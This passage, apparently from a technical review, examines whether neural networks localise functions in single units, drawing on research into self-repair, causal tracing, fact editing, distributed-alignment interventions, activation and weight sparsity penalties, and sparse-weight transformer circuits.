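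Some of this repair comes from rescaling, without any other head or neuron compensating. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining components with a larger effect on the logits. If the correct logit is 15 and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, the logit gains 0.3, which would account for all the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may explain about 30% of self-repair, and attribute another part to small, changing sets of neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote.

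Similar compensation occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. When the researchers skipped a middle or late layer, performance dropped and then recovered over the following layers. Most of the models couldn't recover from the loss of an early layer. So if removing a layer has little effect, that is weaker evidence that the layer has no role when it is a middle layer than when it is an early one.

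### Repair or release?

Some of the opposition between layers exists before anything is removed, although the word "repair" suggests a reaction to damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream in ordinary use. In five of seven model families, these vectors tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and in the OLMo models it appeared only during training. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match, so removing a layer also removes the next layer's correction to it.

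*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair is mostly the loss of a later unit's subtraction when the unit it reads is removed. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the margin in favour of an answer, and a later unit that reads it always subtracts a third of that amount, leaving a margin of 2. Removing the first unit removes both contributions, so the margin falls by 2, to 0. The difference between this fall and the unit's contribution of 3 looks like a repair of 1, but no backup has switched on.

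To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a near-identical one of the opposite truth value. They first found one or two neurons in each model that strongly influenced the answer. They then shifted these neurons' activity step by step from its normal level towards its level for the paired statement, and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on should stay at its resting level until some point and then rise. Of these 68, 52 opposed the first neurons and 16 reinforced them. Ahmad and colleagues had selected the components because their output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the ratio is weak evidence about components in general.

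The proportional response is fairly strong evidence against a sudden switch in this task. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response at intermediate strengths to within about 9% of its range, though the researchers accept that another smooth curve might fit just as well. They tested one kind of question at one token, so self-repair may work differently for other questions or tokens.

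They also show why "removing" a neuron is ambiguous. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activity for a statement and for its partner, and Δ the partner's activity minus the statement's. Setting the neuron to a value v is then equivalent to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where 1 is normal activity, 0 carries no information about truth and −1 is the partner's activity. Take a neuron with activity 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron past its value for a false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of 2, which doubles its normal signal. Neither removes the signal. The midpoint value of 2 would do so for this pair, but a dataset-wide average needn't match the midpoint of any particular pair.

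Switching a unit off also does not always show how much influence it can have. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) counted how many sparse-autoencoder features were strongly connected to each neuron in two small language models. Changing a neuron's activity generally shifted the output more when many features shared that neuron. Amplifying the most widely shared neurons had a strong effect, but deactivating them had a much weaker one.

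Ahmad and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence for localisation. Setting the one or two main neurons to the values they take for the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing a single neuron had this effect. But this neuron's output weights promote "true" and "yes" and suppress "false", so it may encode the choice of which word to say. The knowledge used to judge the statement could still be anywhere earlier in the model.

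### Tracing facts and editing them

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for that knowledge using causal tracing, a method that restores activity instead of removing it. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the representation of the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" unlikely. Finally, they kept the noise but restored the activity at one token and one layer to its original value. If "Seattle" became likely again, the restored activity carried enough information to produce it.

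Two places stood out. One was late in the model at the last token of the prompt, which was unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where most of the effect came from the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues then slightly changed the weights of one middle MLP layer, and the model gave a new answer they had chosen, even to rephrased prompts. Together, these results seemed to show that middle MLP layers store facts.

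Causal tracing is a limited test of sufficiency. The restored activity in the residual stream includes whatever earlier layers added, so it can contain a fact that those layers retrieved. To measure the MLP layers separately, the researchers restored about ten neighbouring ones at a time, so the results point to a broad range of layers rather than a single one.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection between the two results. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two. The layer an edit changed strongly predicted whether the edit would succeed, but adding the tracing result for that fact barely improved the prediction. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect.

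In a network whose layers all add to one residual stream, an edit can succeed in a layer that never held the original fact. Suppose a middle layer adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". If an edit to an earlier layer leads the model to add 5 to the score for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris". A successful edit shows that a change in that place can control the answer, which is useful for correcting a model, but it is poor evidence about where the model stores the information.

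### Interventions on directions

All these experiments change units, heads or layers, but a feature may lie along a direction that matches none of them. For example, two units might represent feature A along (0.6, 0.8) and feature B along (−0.8, 0.6). One input has only A, and another has only B. Copying unit 1's activity from the second input to the first gives (−0.8, 0.8), which is 0.16 of A and 1.12 of B, so changing one unit has changed both features. Replacing only the amount along A's direction with that of the second input removes A and leaves B at zero.

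Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find such directions in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate step, for example that the network first works out whether two objects match. The method rotates a layer's activity for two inputs, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between the inputs, and rotates the result back before the network finishes its computation. Training adjusts the rotation until the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. On a task that required comparing two pairs of objects, the learned directions fitted the hypothesis better than any assignment of the steps to separate units that the researchers found. A function can therefore be localised to directions in a layer's activity without being localised to particular units.

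Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that the search can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose unit 1 is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it's absent, but has no effect on later layers. Unit 2 is always 0, although later layers would respond if it became active. The network carries the feature somewhere else. Copying either unit's value from an input with the feature to one without it changes nothing, because unit 1 doesn't affect later layers and unit 2 has the same value for both inputs.

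Next, we copy the amount along the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71). This amount is 0.71 when the feature is present and 0 when it's absent, so the copy adds (0.5, 0.5) to the activity. Unit 2 becomes active and the output changes. This effect runs through a *dormant pathway* that the network doesn't use on real inputs, although the experiment appears to locate the feature in this direction.

Makelov and colleagues linked this problem to factual editing. A small weight edit can act much like a swap along a single direction, so it may also work through a dormant pathway. That would help explain why edits succeed in places where tracing finds nothing.

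Ahmad and colleagues note that researchers dispute how damaging the objection is. A real feature direction may also include some activity that no later layer reads, so finding an unread part doesn't prove the result false. Discarding the unread part and repeating the swap is more informative. In the example, this leaves only unit 2, and the effect disappears. If a direction still works after this step, the simplest form of the objection doesn't apply to it. Because the method chooses its directions by how well they change the output, a successful swap without this check is only moderate evidence.

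### One weight that a model cannot lose

Some components are indispensable. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight to zero in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and the model could no longer write meaningful text. Its accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to about the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, did far less harm. They found at least one such weight in several other models.

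Removing a single critical weight from a large network can destroy nearly all of its abilities. This is an exception to the idea that large networks tolerate the loss of any small part. The weight produces one exceptionally large activation that persists through later layers, all of which depend on it. Because the damage is so broad, the finding doesn't localise any particular function.

### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

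The strongest recent case for locality concerns small groups of neurons. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* stated the usual view in 2024: interpretable features typically combine extremely many neurons, so a circuit described in terms of neurons would be too large to understand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, tested that view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model without the special training that *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* relies on.

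One task was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars". For each neuron, they estimated how much it contributed to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates and set the others to their average activity. They scored the result by its *faithfulness*,

faithfulness = (d_circuit − d_none) / (d_full − d_none),

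where d is the average logit difference with only the circuit working normally, with all neurons at their averages, or with the full model. If the full model gives 4, the circuit 3.6 and the averages alone 0, faithfulness is 0.9. *Completeness* applies the same formula after setting the circuit itself to its averages and leaving the other neurons alone. It should be close to 0, because a high value would mean that other neurons can do the job. This second test addresses the redundant copies that single-unit removal misses.

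About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The same task required about as many sparse-autoencoder features. When Arora and colleagues described the circuit using the MLP layers' output channels instead of the hidden neurons, they needed about 100 times as many units. They suggest that the hidden neurons do better because their axes are privileged.

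They also examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question they found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These formed six clusters, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the clusters altered the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model output the capital of a different state. Changing the sixth cluster, "state", had no such effect. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model output the state instead of its capital for most of a set of 50 questions.

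These results are strong evidence that individual neurons can help explain language models, but they support a weaker claim than a single-region explanation. The "say a capital" neuron influences one step of the answer, and the model still has to work out which state contains Dallas. The 200 neurons for verb agreement can determine whether the model produces "is" or "are" only while every other MLP neuron is held at its average for similar sentences. Those averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, so the experiment locates the difference between singular and plural but leaves out most of the machinery for producing a verb. The count also excludes the attention heads that carry information from the noun to the verb. The tests don't establish that the 200 neurons serve only grammatical number.

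## Training experiments that penalise activations

The small groups of influential neurons that Arora and colleagues found were in a model that nobody had trained to have them. Researchers have also tried to create local units deliberately, by making hidden activity costly during training. The simplest version minimises

task loss + λ × (average L1 norm of the hidden activity),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under the right conditions this concentrates each feature on a few units. It does much less to stop several features from using the same unit.

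### Why the L1 norm favours single units

In the dense code for kittens, spreading a concept over four units doubled its L1 norm without changing its L2 norm. More generally, if a feature with an L2 norm of 1 activates k units equally, each unit has activity 1/√k, so the L1 norm is k × 1/√k = √k. The L1 penalty for a feature spread over 100 units is therefore ten times as large as for a feature on one unit.

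This comparison holds the L2 norm fixed, but training may not. Suppose the next layer reads the feature as a weighted sum of the units. If something limits the L2 norm of those weights, such as a penalty on their squares, sending a signal of a given size through a single unit gives the lowest activation penalty. If each weight instead has its own upper limit, only the sum of the activities matters, so the activation penalty is the same whether one unit carries the signal or a hundred do. If nothing limits the weights, the network can lower the activation penalty by shrinking the activity and enlarging the weights.

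The argument also considers only one feature at a time, which is reasonable for rare features but not for features that are always present. For example, if two independent features have values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each has its own unit, the average L1 norm is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees, so that both units carry both features, lowers the average to 0.94 because the features always partly cancel on one of the units. An L1 penalty therefore favours mixing such features.

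### When two features pick the same unit

Even when features are rare, a penalty on spreading isn't a penalty on sharing. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Incidental polysemanticity* with a small network that has at least as many units as features. Each input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Feature i activates the m hidden units according to a list of weights Wᵢ, and the network uses the same weights to read the feature back, setting negative outputs to zero. Training minimises

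Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ],

where j runs over all features other than i. The first term penalises reading a feature at the wrong strength, the second penalises interference, and the third is the L1 penalty. Because the same weights store and read each feature, the network can't shrink its activity and compensate elsewhere.

The penalty sets up a competition among the weights of each feature. Ignoring interference and a constant factor, training changes a positive weight w at the rate

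(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ.

Growth is proportional to the weight, but the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, so weights above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and smaller ones shrink. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a feature uses 25 units with weights of about 0.2. The squared length of Wᵢ settles near 0.95, which puts the threshold at 0.2, and weights below that fall to zero. When only four weights of about 0.5 remain, the squared length is near 0.98 and the threshold has risen to 0.5. Eventually one unit is left, most often the one that started with the largest weight.

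The starting weights are random, so two features can end up on the same unit by chance. If n features each pick one of m units at random, any two of them pick the same unit with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

For 100 features and 1,000 units this is 4,950/1,000, or about 5, even though there are ten times as many units as features.

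Only about half of these collisions last. If both features have weights of the same sign on the shared unit, each adds to the other's output, and this interference pushes at least one of them off the unit. If their weights have opposite signs, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. Both features then produce the correct output and incur the same L1 penalty as they would on separate units, so separating them would not lower the loss. The expected number of shared units is therefore about n²/(4m), or 2.5 in the example. When Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units, the number of shared units roughly followed this formula, which predicts 64 for the smallest network and 4 for the largest.

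The formula works even with as many units as features, when three or more features often fall on the same unit. This may be because each unit has two places for features, one positive and one negative. If displaced features move at random to free places, the n features occupy n of the 2m places. The expected number of units with both places occupied is then n(n − 1)/(4m − 2), almost the same number as the formula gives.

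Adding units is an inefficient way to prevent this kind of sharing. Reducing the expected number of shared units to one takes about 2,500 units for 100 features and 25 million for 10,000. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a shared unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further. They hope each copy will then keep one of the features.

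The result depends heavily on the assumption that each input contains only one feature. If two features with opposite weights on a unit occur together, they cancel and the network outputs neither. A commenter on the post predicted that sharing would probably disappear if features occurred together often enough. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together. The hidden units in this network can also take negative values, which ReLU units can't, so features in a ReLU layer would have to share a unit differently. Sharing can also have causes other than the L1 penalty. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the units can lead to incidental sharing.

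Shared units are harder to count in a language model because one word can have several meanings. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may seem to represent two concepts when it only detects the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work on polysemantic neurons did not check for this.

### Making mixed units expensive

Training can also penalise sharing more directly. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves that a penalty on squared activity, which the paper calls energy, can do this if no unit's activity may fall below zero. A squared penalty alone favours no particular axes, but under this constraint a unit that carries both positive and negative values needs a constant baseline to stay above zero, and the baseline adds to the penalty.

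In the earlier example of two features with values between −1 and 1, a unit that carries only the first, e₁, can reach −1, so it needs a baseline of 1. A unit that carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ can reach −1.4, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. A unit's average squared activity is the variance of its signal, which is 1/3 in both cases, plus its squared baseline. The total is therefore 2 × (0.33 + 1) = 2.67 for two units that carry one feature each, and 2 × (0.33 + 1.96) = 4.59 for two mixed units that carry 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂.

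The baseline a unit needs is the sum of the absolute weights it gives to the features, so the energy cost works like an L1 penalty on the features each unit carries. The ordinary activity penalty applies instead to the units each feature uses. Whittington and colleagues point out that moving a feature from one unit to four, at half strength each, doubles the L1 norm but leaves the energy unchanged. Their constraints favour units with one meaning without limiting how many units share it. In van Gelder's terms, the resulting code can be extended but isn't superposed.

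The proof requires independent features with symmetric ranges, and activity that is a linear function of them. It also fixes the total variance of the activity, since otherwise zero activity would minimise the penalty. A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the features, provided they have at least as many units as features. Whittington and colleagues later corrected this theorem because the published version omitted necessary assumptions, including a fixed size for the read-out weights. Neither theorem covers the case where a network has more features than units, which is the main reason for superposition.

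In simulations with six independent features, small linear networks learned separate units for each feature only when the researchers combined non-negativity with penalties on both activity and weights. Sparsity constraints did not separate the features. This is not surprising, because the values were uniformly distributed and an L1 penalty can favour mixing such values. In deeper networks with non-linear inputs, only the later layers had separate units. The method also did well on a standard set of artificial images with six independent properties. The evidence is good for features that vary independently, but the theory predicts units that mix features when the features depend on each other, as many features of text do.

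### Softmax linear units

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to discourage spreading in full-sized language models by changing the activation function instead of the loss. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

The softmax assigns each unit a positive share, with the shares adding up to 1 and the most active units getting much larger ones. Multiplying each activation by its share turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same L2 norm, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one unit therefore keeps almost all its strength, while one spread equally over four units loses three-quarters.

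With this change alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The loss in performance disappeared when the researchers followed the activation function with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector of activity to a standard size. They trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, and each performed as well as an ordinary model within about 5% of its size.

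Some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on texts that strongly activated each neuron, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with between 1 and 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the original and modified versions, so the new function wasn't responsible for all of the gain.

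The normalisation step may also have restored features that the activation function had suppressed. Multiplying a vector by a constant doesn't change the result of normalising it, so a pattern that the softmax shrinks to a quarter of its size returns to full strength if no stronger feature is present. Elhage and colleagues saw signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples of its activity from before and after normalisation, and found that unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations after normalisation. The check was informal and not blind, but its result fits the mathematics of normalisation. Someone who studied only the activity before normalisation could miss features that the model needs.

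The recovery in performance suggests that models benefit from features spread over several units. This evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers originally added the normalisation to fix problems with the scale of activity, which may also have improved performance. The interpretability gain is also uncertain, because the test looked only at strong activations. These can suggest that a neuron has a single meaning even when its weaker activations do not, as in AlexNet. Elhage and colleagues later wrote that they had become more pessimistic about this measure, especially for models designed to make strong activations look clean.

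### Mixed meanings with one active unit

An activation function that lets only one unit fire at a time would prevent features from being spread over several units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they trained models with this kind of function and still found neurons with several meanings. They explain this with a calculation about cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token).

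Suppose each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature predicts a different token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token perfectly, but the other three tokens each get a probability of ⅓ the rest of the time, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

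In this setting, a neuron lowers the loss by the entropy of its own on-off state, which is highest when it fires for half of all inputs. A neuron for one feature that occurs in 1% of inputs lowers the loss by 0.056, while a neuron for fifty such features lowers it by 0.69. Cross-entropy therefore favours grouping rare features together. But if A occurred in more than 40% of inputs and the other three features were equally common, a neuron for A alone would lower the loss more than one for A and B.

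The choice of loss also matters here. With squared error and four equally common features, both arrangements have an average error of 0.5. If A is more common than the others, the arrangement with a neuron for A alone has the lower error. Bricken and colleagues note that this makes squared error safer for sparse autoencoders.

The example still involves a shortage, but of states instead of directions. One neuron with two states can't distinguish four cases, so the model has to group some of them. A layer with a unit for each case could keep them apart. A language model that uses one unit at a time would need a separate unit for every combination of features, such as French text inside a quoted string, because it can't activate "French" and "quoted" together. The calculation shows convincingly that extreme sparsity doesn't guarantee single meanings. Bricken and colleagues conclude more broadly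 that no change of architecture will produce fully monosemantic language models. That conclusion is harder to assess because they describe the supporting experiments only briefly.

### Effects on accuracy

Sparse activity can be useful even if the units have no clear meaning, for example because a computer can save time by skipping calculations that involve inactive units. Speed and accuracy are therefore weak evidence of localisation. *Sparseout* (Khan and Stavness, 2019) adapts dropout so that a number q controls how sparse a layer's activity is. Values of q below 2 make it sparser than ordinary dropout does, and values above 2 make it denser. The table shows the error rates of image classifiers on two sets of small photographs, and the perplexity of recurrent language models on two collections of text. Lower is better for both.

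| Test | Sparser activity | Ordinary dropout | Denser activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images (10 classes) | 7.58% | 4.59% | 3.63% |
| CIFAR-100 images (100 classes) | 25.87% | 21.66% | 19.07% |
| Penn Treebank text | 60.57 | 62.13 | 62.70 |
| WikiText-2 text | 67.17 | 68.34 | 70.18 |

Sparser activity helped on the text task but hurt on the image task. Khan and Stavness suggest that the difference comes from the data, since language has many rare features, but they acknowledge that the two tasks also used different kinds of network.

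They measured sparsity with Hoyer's formula, which doesn't measure whether each unit has a single meaning. In the sparse code for kittens, adult cats, puppies and adult dogs, each concept activates two of eight units and shares both with other concepts. Hoyer's measure is 0.77 for this code, and it would be the same if each concept had two units of its own, because each would still activate two of eight.

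*Selectivity considered harmful* tested the effect of class selectivity in individual units by adding a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalised it. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy significantly in every model and dataset tested, whereas penalising it often did no harm. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. In a larger network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%.

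This is strong evidence that these image classifiers don't need class-selective units, but they may still need local features. A unit that responds only to wheels has modest class selectivity, because cars, lorries and aeroplanes all have wheels. Forcing that unit to respond only to cars would raise its selectivity but make it useless for recognising lorries, which may be one reason why rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy.

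## Training experiments with sparse weights

A penalty on activity limits how many units respond to an input, but each unit can still connect to thousands of others. Researchers can instead limit the number of connections. This discourages spreading a feature across many units, because each extra unit needs its own connections to receive the feature and pass it on.

Suppose a network uses two earlier units to compute whether text is inside a quoted string, and three later units use the result. Representing this feature with one unit takes five connections, while representing it with ten units, each connected to the same earlier and later units, takes fifty.

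As with activity, an L2 penalty on weights doesn't discourage spreading a feature across units, but an L1 penalty or a limit on L0 does. If k units relay a signal from one earlier unit to one later unit, and every weight is 1/√k, the full signal arrives whatever the value of k. The sum of squared weights is always 2, while the sum of absolute weights is 2√k and the number of non-zero weights is 2k.

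The number of non-zero weights also depends on the basis, so training with few connections favours features that line up with units, even in the residual stream.

Limiting the number of non-zero weights has a less direct effect on whether features share units. The triangle that stores three features in two units has five non-zero weights, while giving each feature its own unit takes three, so the limit favours separate units if the layer is wide enough. However, storing two features as positive and negative values of one unit takes two weights, the same as using two units, so the limit doesn't rule out this kind of sharing.

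If the features match the units, two units with no connection between them can't interfere. The post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this the big advantage of sparse weights. In a small example from *MINAR* (2026), a network that learned the Bellman-Ford method for finding shortest paths had a circuit of just ten edges by epoch 3,000 of training. The paper suggests that limiting a network's capacity, here through regularisation, makes the network less likely to use several neurons for one feature.

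### Training with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code with a strict limit on L0, the number of nonzero weights. L0 has no useful derivative, so they enforced the limit outside the training loss. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. Keeping half the weights, for example, turns (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.05) into (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0). The surviving weights keep their full size, whereas an L1 penalty would shrink them. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the next training step still updates it.

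The models started dense, and the researchers tightened the limit on non-zero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. At many points in the model, the researchers also kept only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values. They tried adding a smooth approximation of L0 to the loss, but on a toy language task it performed slightly worse than the limit at every level of sparsity.

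The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations of some code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. Nodes could be neurons, attention channels, or the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The researchers learned a yes-or-no value for whether to keep each node by minimising a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes kept, and they froze the rest at their average activity over the training data. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

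On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges (non-zero weights between nodes) as circuits in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. In the reverse test, the researchers deleted the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact. This severely impaired performance on the task, so the remaining nodes could not adequately replace the circuit.

The sixteen-fold difference may exaggerate how much more local the features are. Suppose a circuit connects ten nodes to ten others. In a dense model it has 100 edges, but if only one weight in ten is non-zero, it has about 10 edges, even though both circuits have 20 nodes. The number of nodes is a better guide to how many units carry a feature.

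Including residual channels among the nodes may also put the dense model at a disadvantage. Arora and colleagues found that a dense model's circuit was far larger when they described it with the MLP layers' output channels instead of their hidden neurons.

### A circuit for closing quotes

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer become active at the token that opens the string. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects a mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two types.

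An attention head in layer 10 then carries the opening mark's type to the end of the string. Attention heads compare a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, and copy *values* mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. In this circuit, the query is nearly constant, the detector neuron supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value. The head therefore finds the opening mark, copies its type and raises the score of the matching closing mark.

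Gao and colleagues checked that the query is close to constant. Fixing it at one value across all the training data raised the model's loss by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

This makes "inside a quoted string" an unusually local feature. Across the training data, a channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The channel is therefore nearly exclusive to this feature, as well as readable and necessary for the task. But the researchers picked it as a good example and say that not all nodes are as clean. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of these, so some of the neurons and channels may have other functions too.

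### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It first detects opening brackets. An attention head in layer 2 then averages the detector's activity by attending almost equally to every token so far. It writes this average to a single residual channel, whose strength represents the depth of nesting. A head in layer 4 applies a threshold, so the model predicts two closing brackets only when the average is high enough.

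An average is a poor way to count opening brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. If an opening bracket adds 1 and any other token adds 0, the average over 20 tokens is 0.1 for two opening brackets and 0.05 for one. But two in 50 tokens average only 0.04, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one.

The researchers predicted two mistakes from this mechanism, and the complete model made both. On long nested lists, it closed only one bracket. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, it closed two. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they count in a similar way.

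These predictions are some of the best evidence in the study because Gao and colleagues tested them on the whole model, not just on the extracted circuit. But the circuit is more complicated than this description. To keep the description short, the researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

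A third circuit tracks the type of a variable. The model copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value, and later uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers could follow this algorithm, but they describe the circuit as only partly disentangled.

### Fewer weights, wider layers or less activity

Sparse weights, wide layers and sparse activity have different effects. When Gao and colleagues reduced the number of non-zero weights in a model of fixed size, its circuits became smaller but it predicted code less well. When they widened the layers and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, its predictions and circuits improved. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more units, so it can more easily give features their own units.

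Making activity sparser helped at first, but past a certain point it worsened the trade-off between accuracy and circuit size. As the weights became sparser, activity in the residual stream also became sparser without a separate constraint. With sparse weights, more units could be active at once before features started to share them.

Small circuits don't guarantee simple units. The researchers tested whether they could replace each node's activity with just two values, one for "off" and one for "on". This generally worked better in models with more non-zero weights, even though having fewer makes circuits smaller. Two values may not be enough for a node like the nesting channel, which has to distinguish text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Longer training improved the model's predictions but generally made its circuits larger.

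Even in the sparse models, a concept often extended over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks. It did so much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition within small groups of nodes might be useful to a model, or that much wider layers might remove it.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit can do a task without showing how the whole model does it. *Causal scrubbing*, which swaps in activity from other inputs, is a stricter test than freezing nodes at their averages. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, any value the node normally takes should work. If it treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, they should be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass. In early tests, meeting the requirement for irrelevant nodes alone was much harder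 than getting a circuit to work with those nodes frozen at their averages.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on simple English stories, but counted nodes instead of edges, which tests more directly whether fewer units are involved. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks that required choosing a pronoun. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

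Drori then tried to extract a circuit for a nonsense task that the model doesn't do, which was to follow a phrase about a man with "is" and a phrase about a woman with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. A circuit of about ten nodes chose between "he" and "she" equally well.

Deleting nodes can give a circuit an ability that the complete model lacks, because it can remove cancellation. If one node adds 1 to the score for "is" after a man's name and another subtracts 1, the complete model shows no preference, but deleting the second node creates a preference for "is". A commenter on Drori's post warned that choosing which nodes to delete from a large network can produce almost any result.

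Some nodes also had a different meaning in a circuit than in the complete model. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the complete model its activity on the last token of a sentence didn't. In another test, Drori used prompts such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the right continuation is "her". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the pronoun of the other gender. Many of the 77 successful searches found this shortcut. It fails when both names have the same gender, but the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts.

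Layer normalisation causes part of the problem by amplifying the few nodes that remain, and this rescaling also contributes to self-repair. When Drori prevented the amplification, circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so this was not a complete solution.

Drori mostly set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average values because this gave smaller circuits. He notes that averages might have been more faithful. Drori's results concern the search for circuits and don't show that sparse training itself fails. But they weaken the sixteen-fold comparison, which relies on a similar search. The quote and bracket circuits have better support, because the researchers checked them by hand and tested the bracket mechanism on the complete model.

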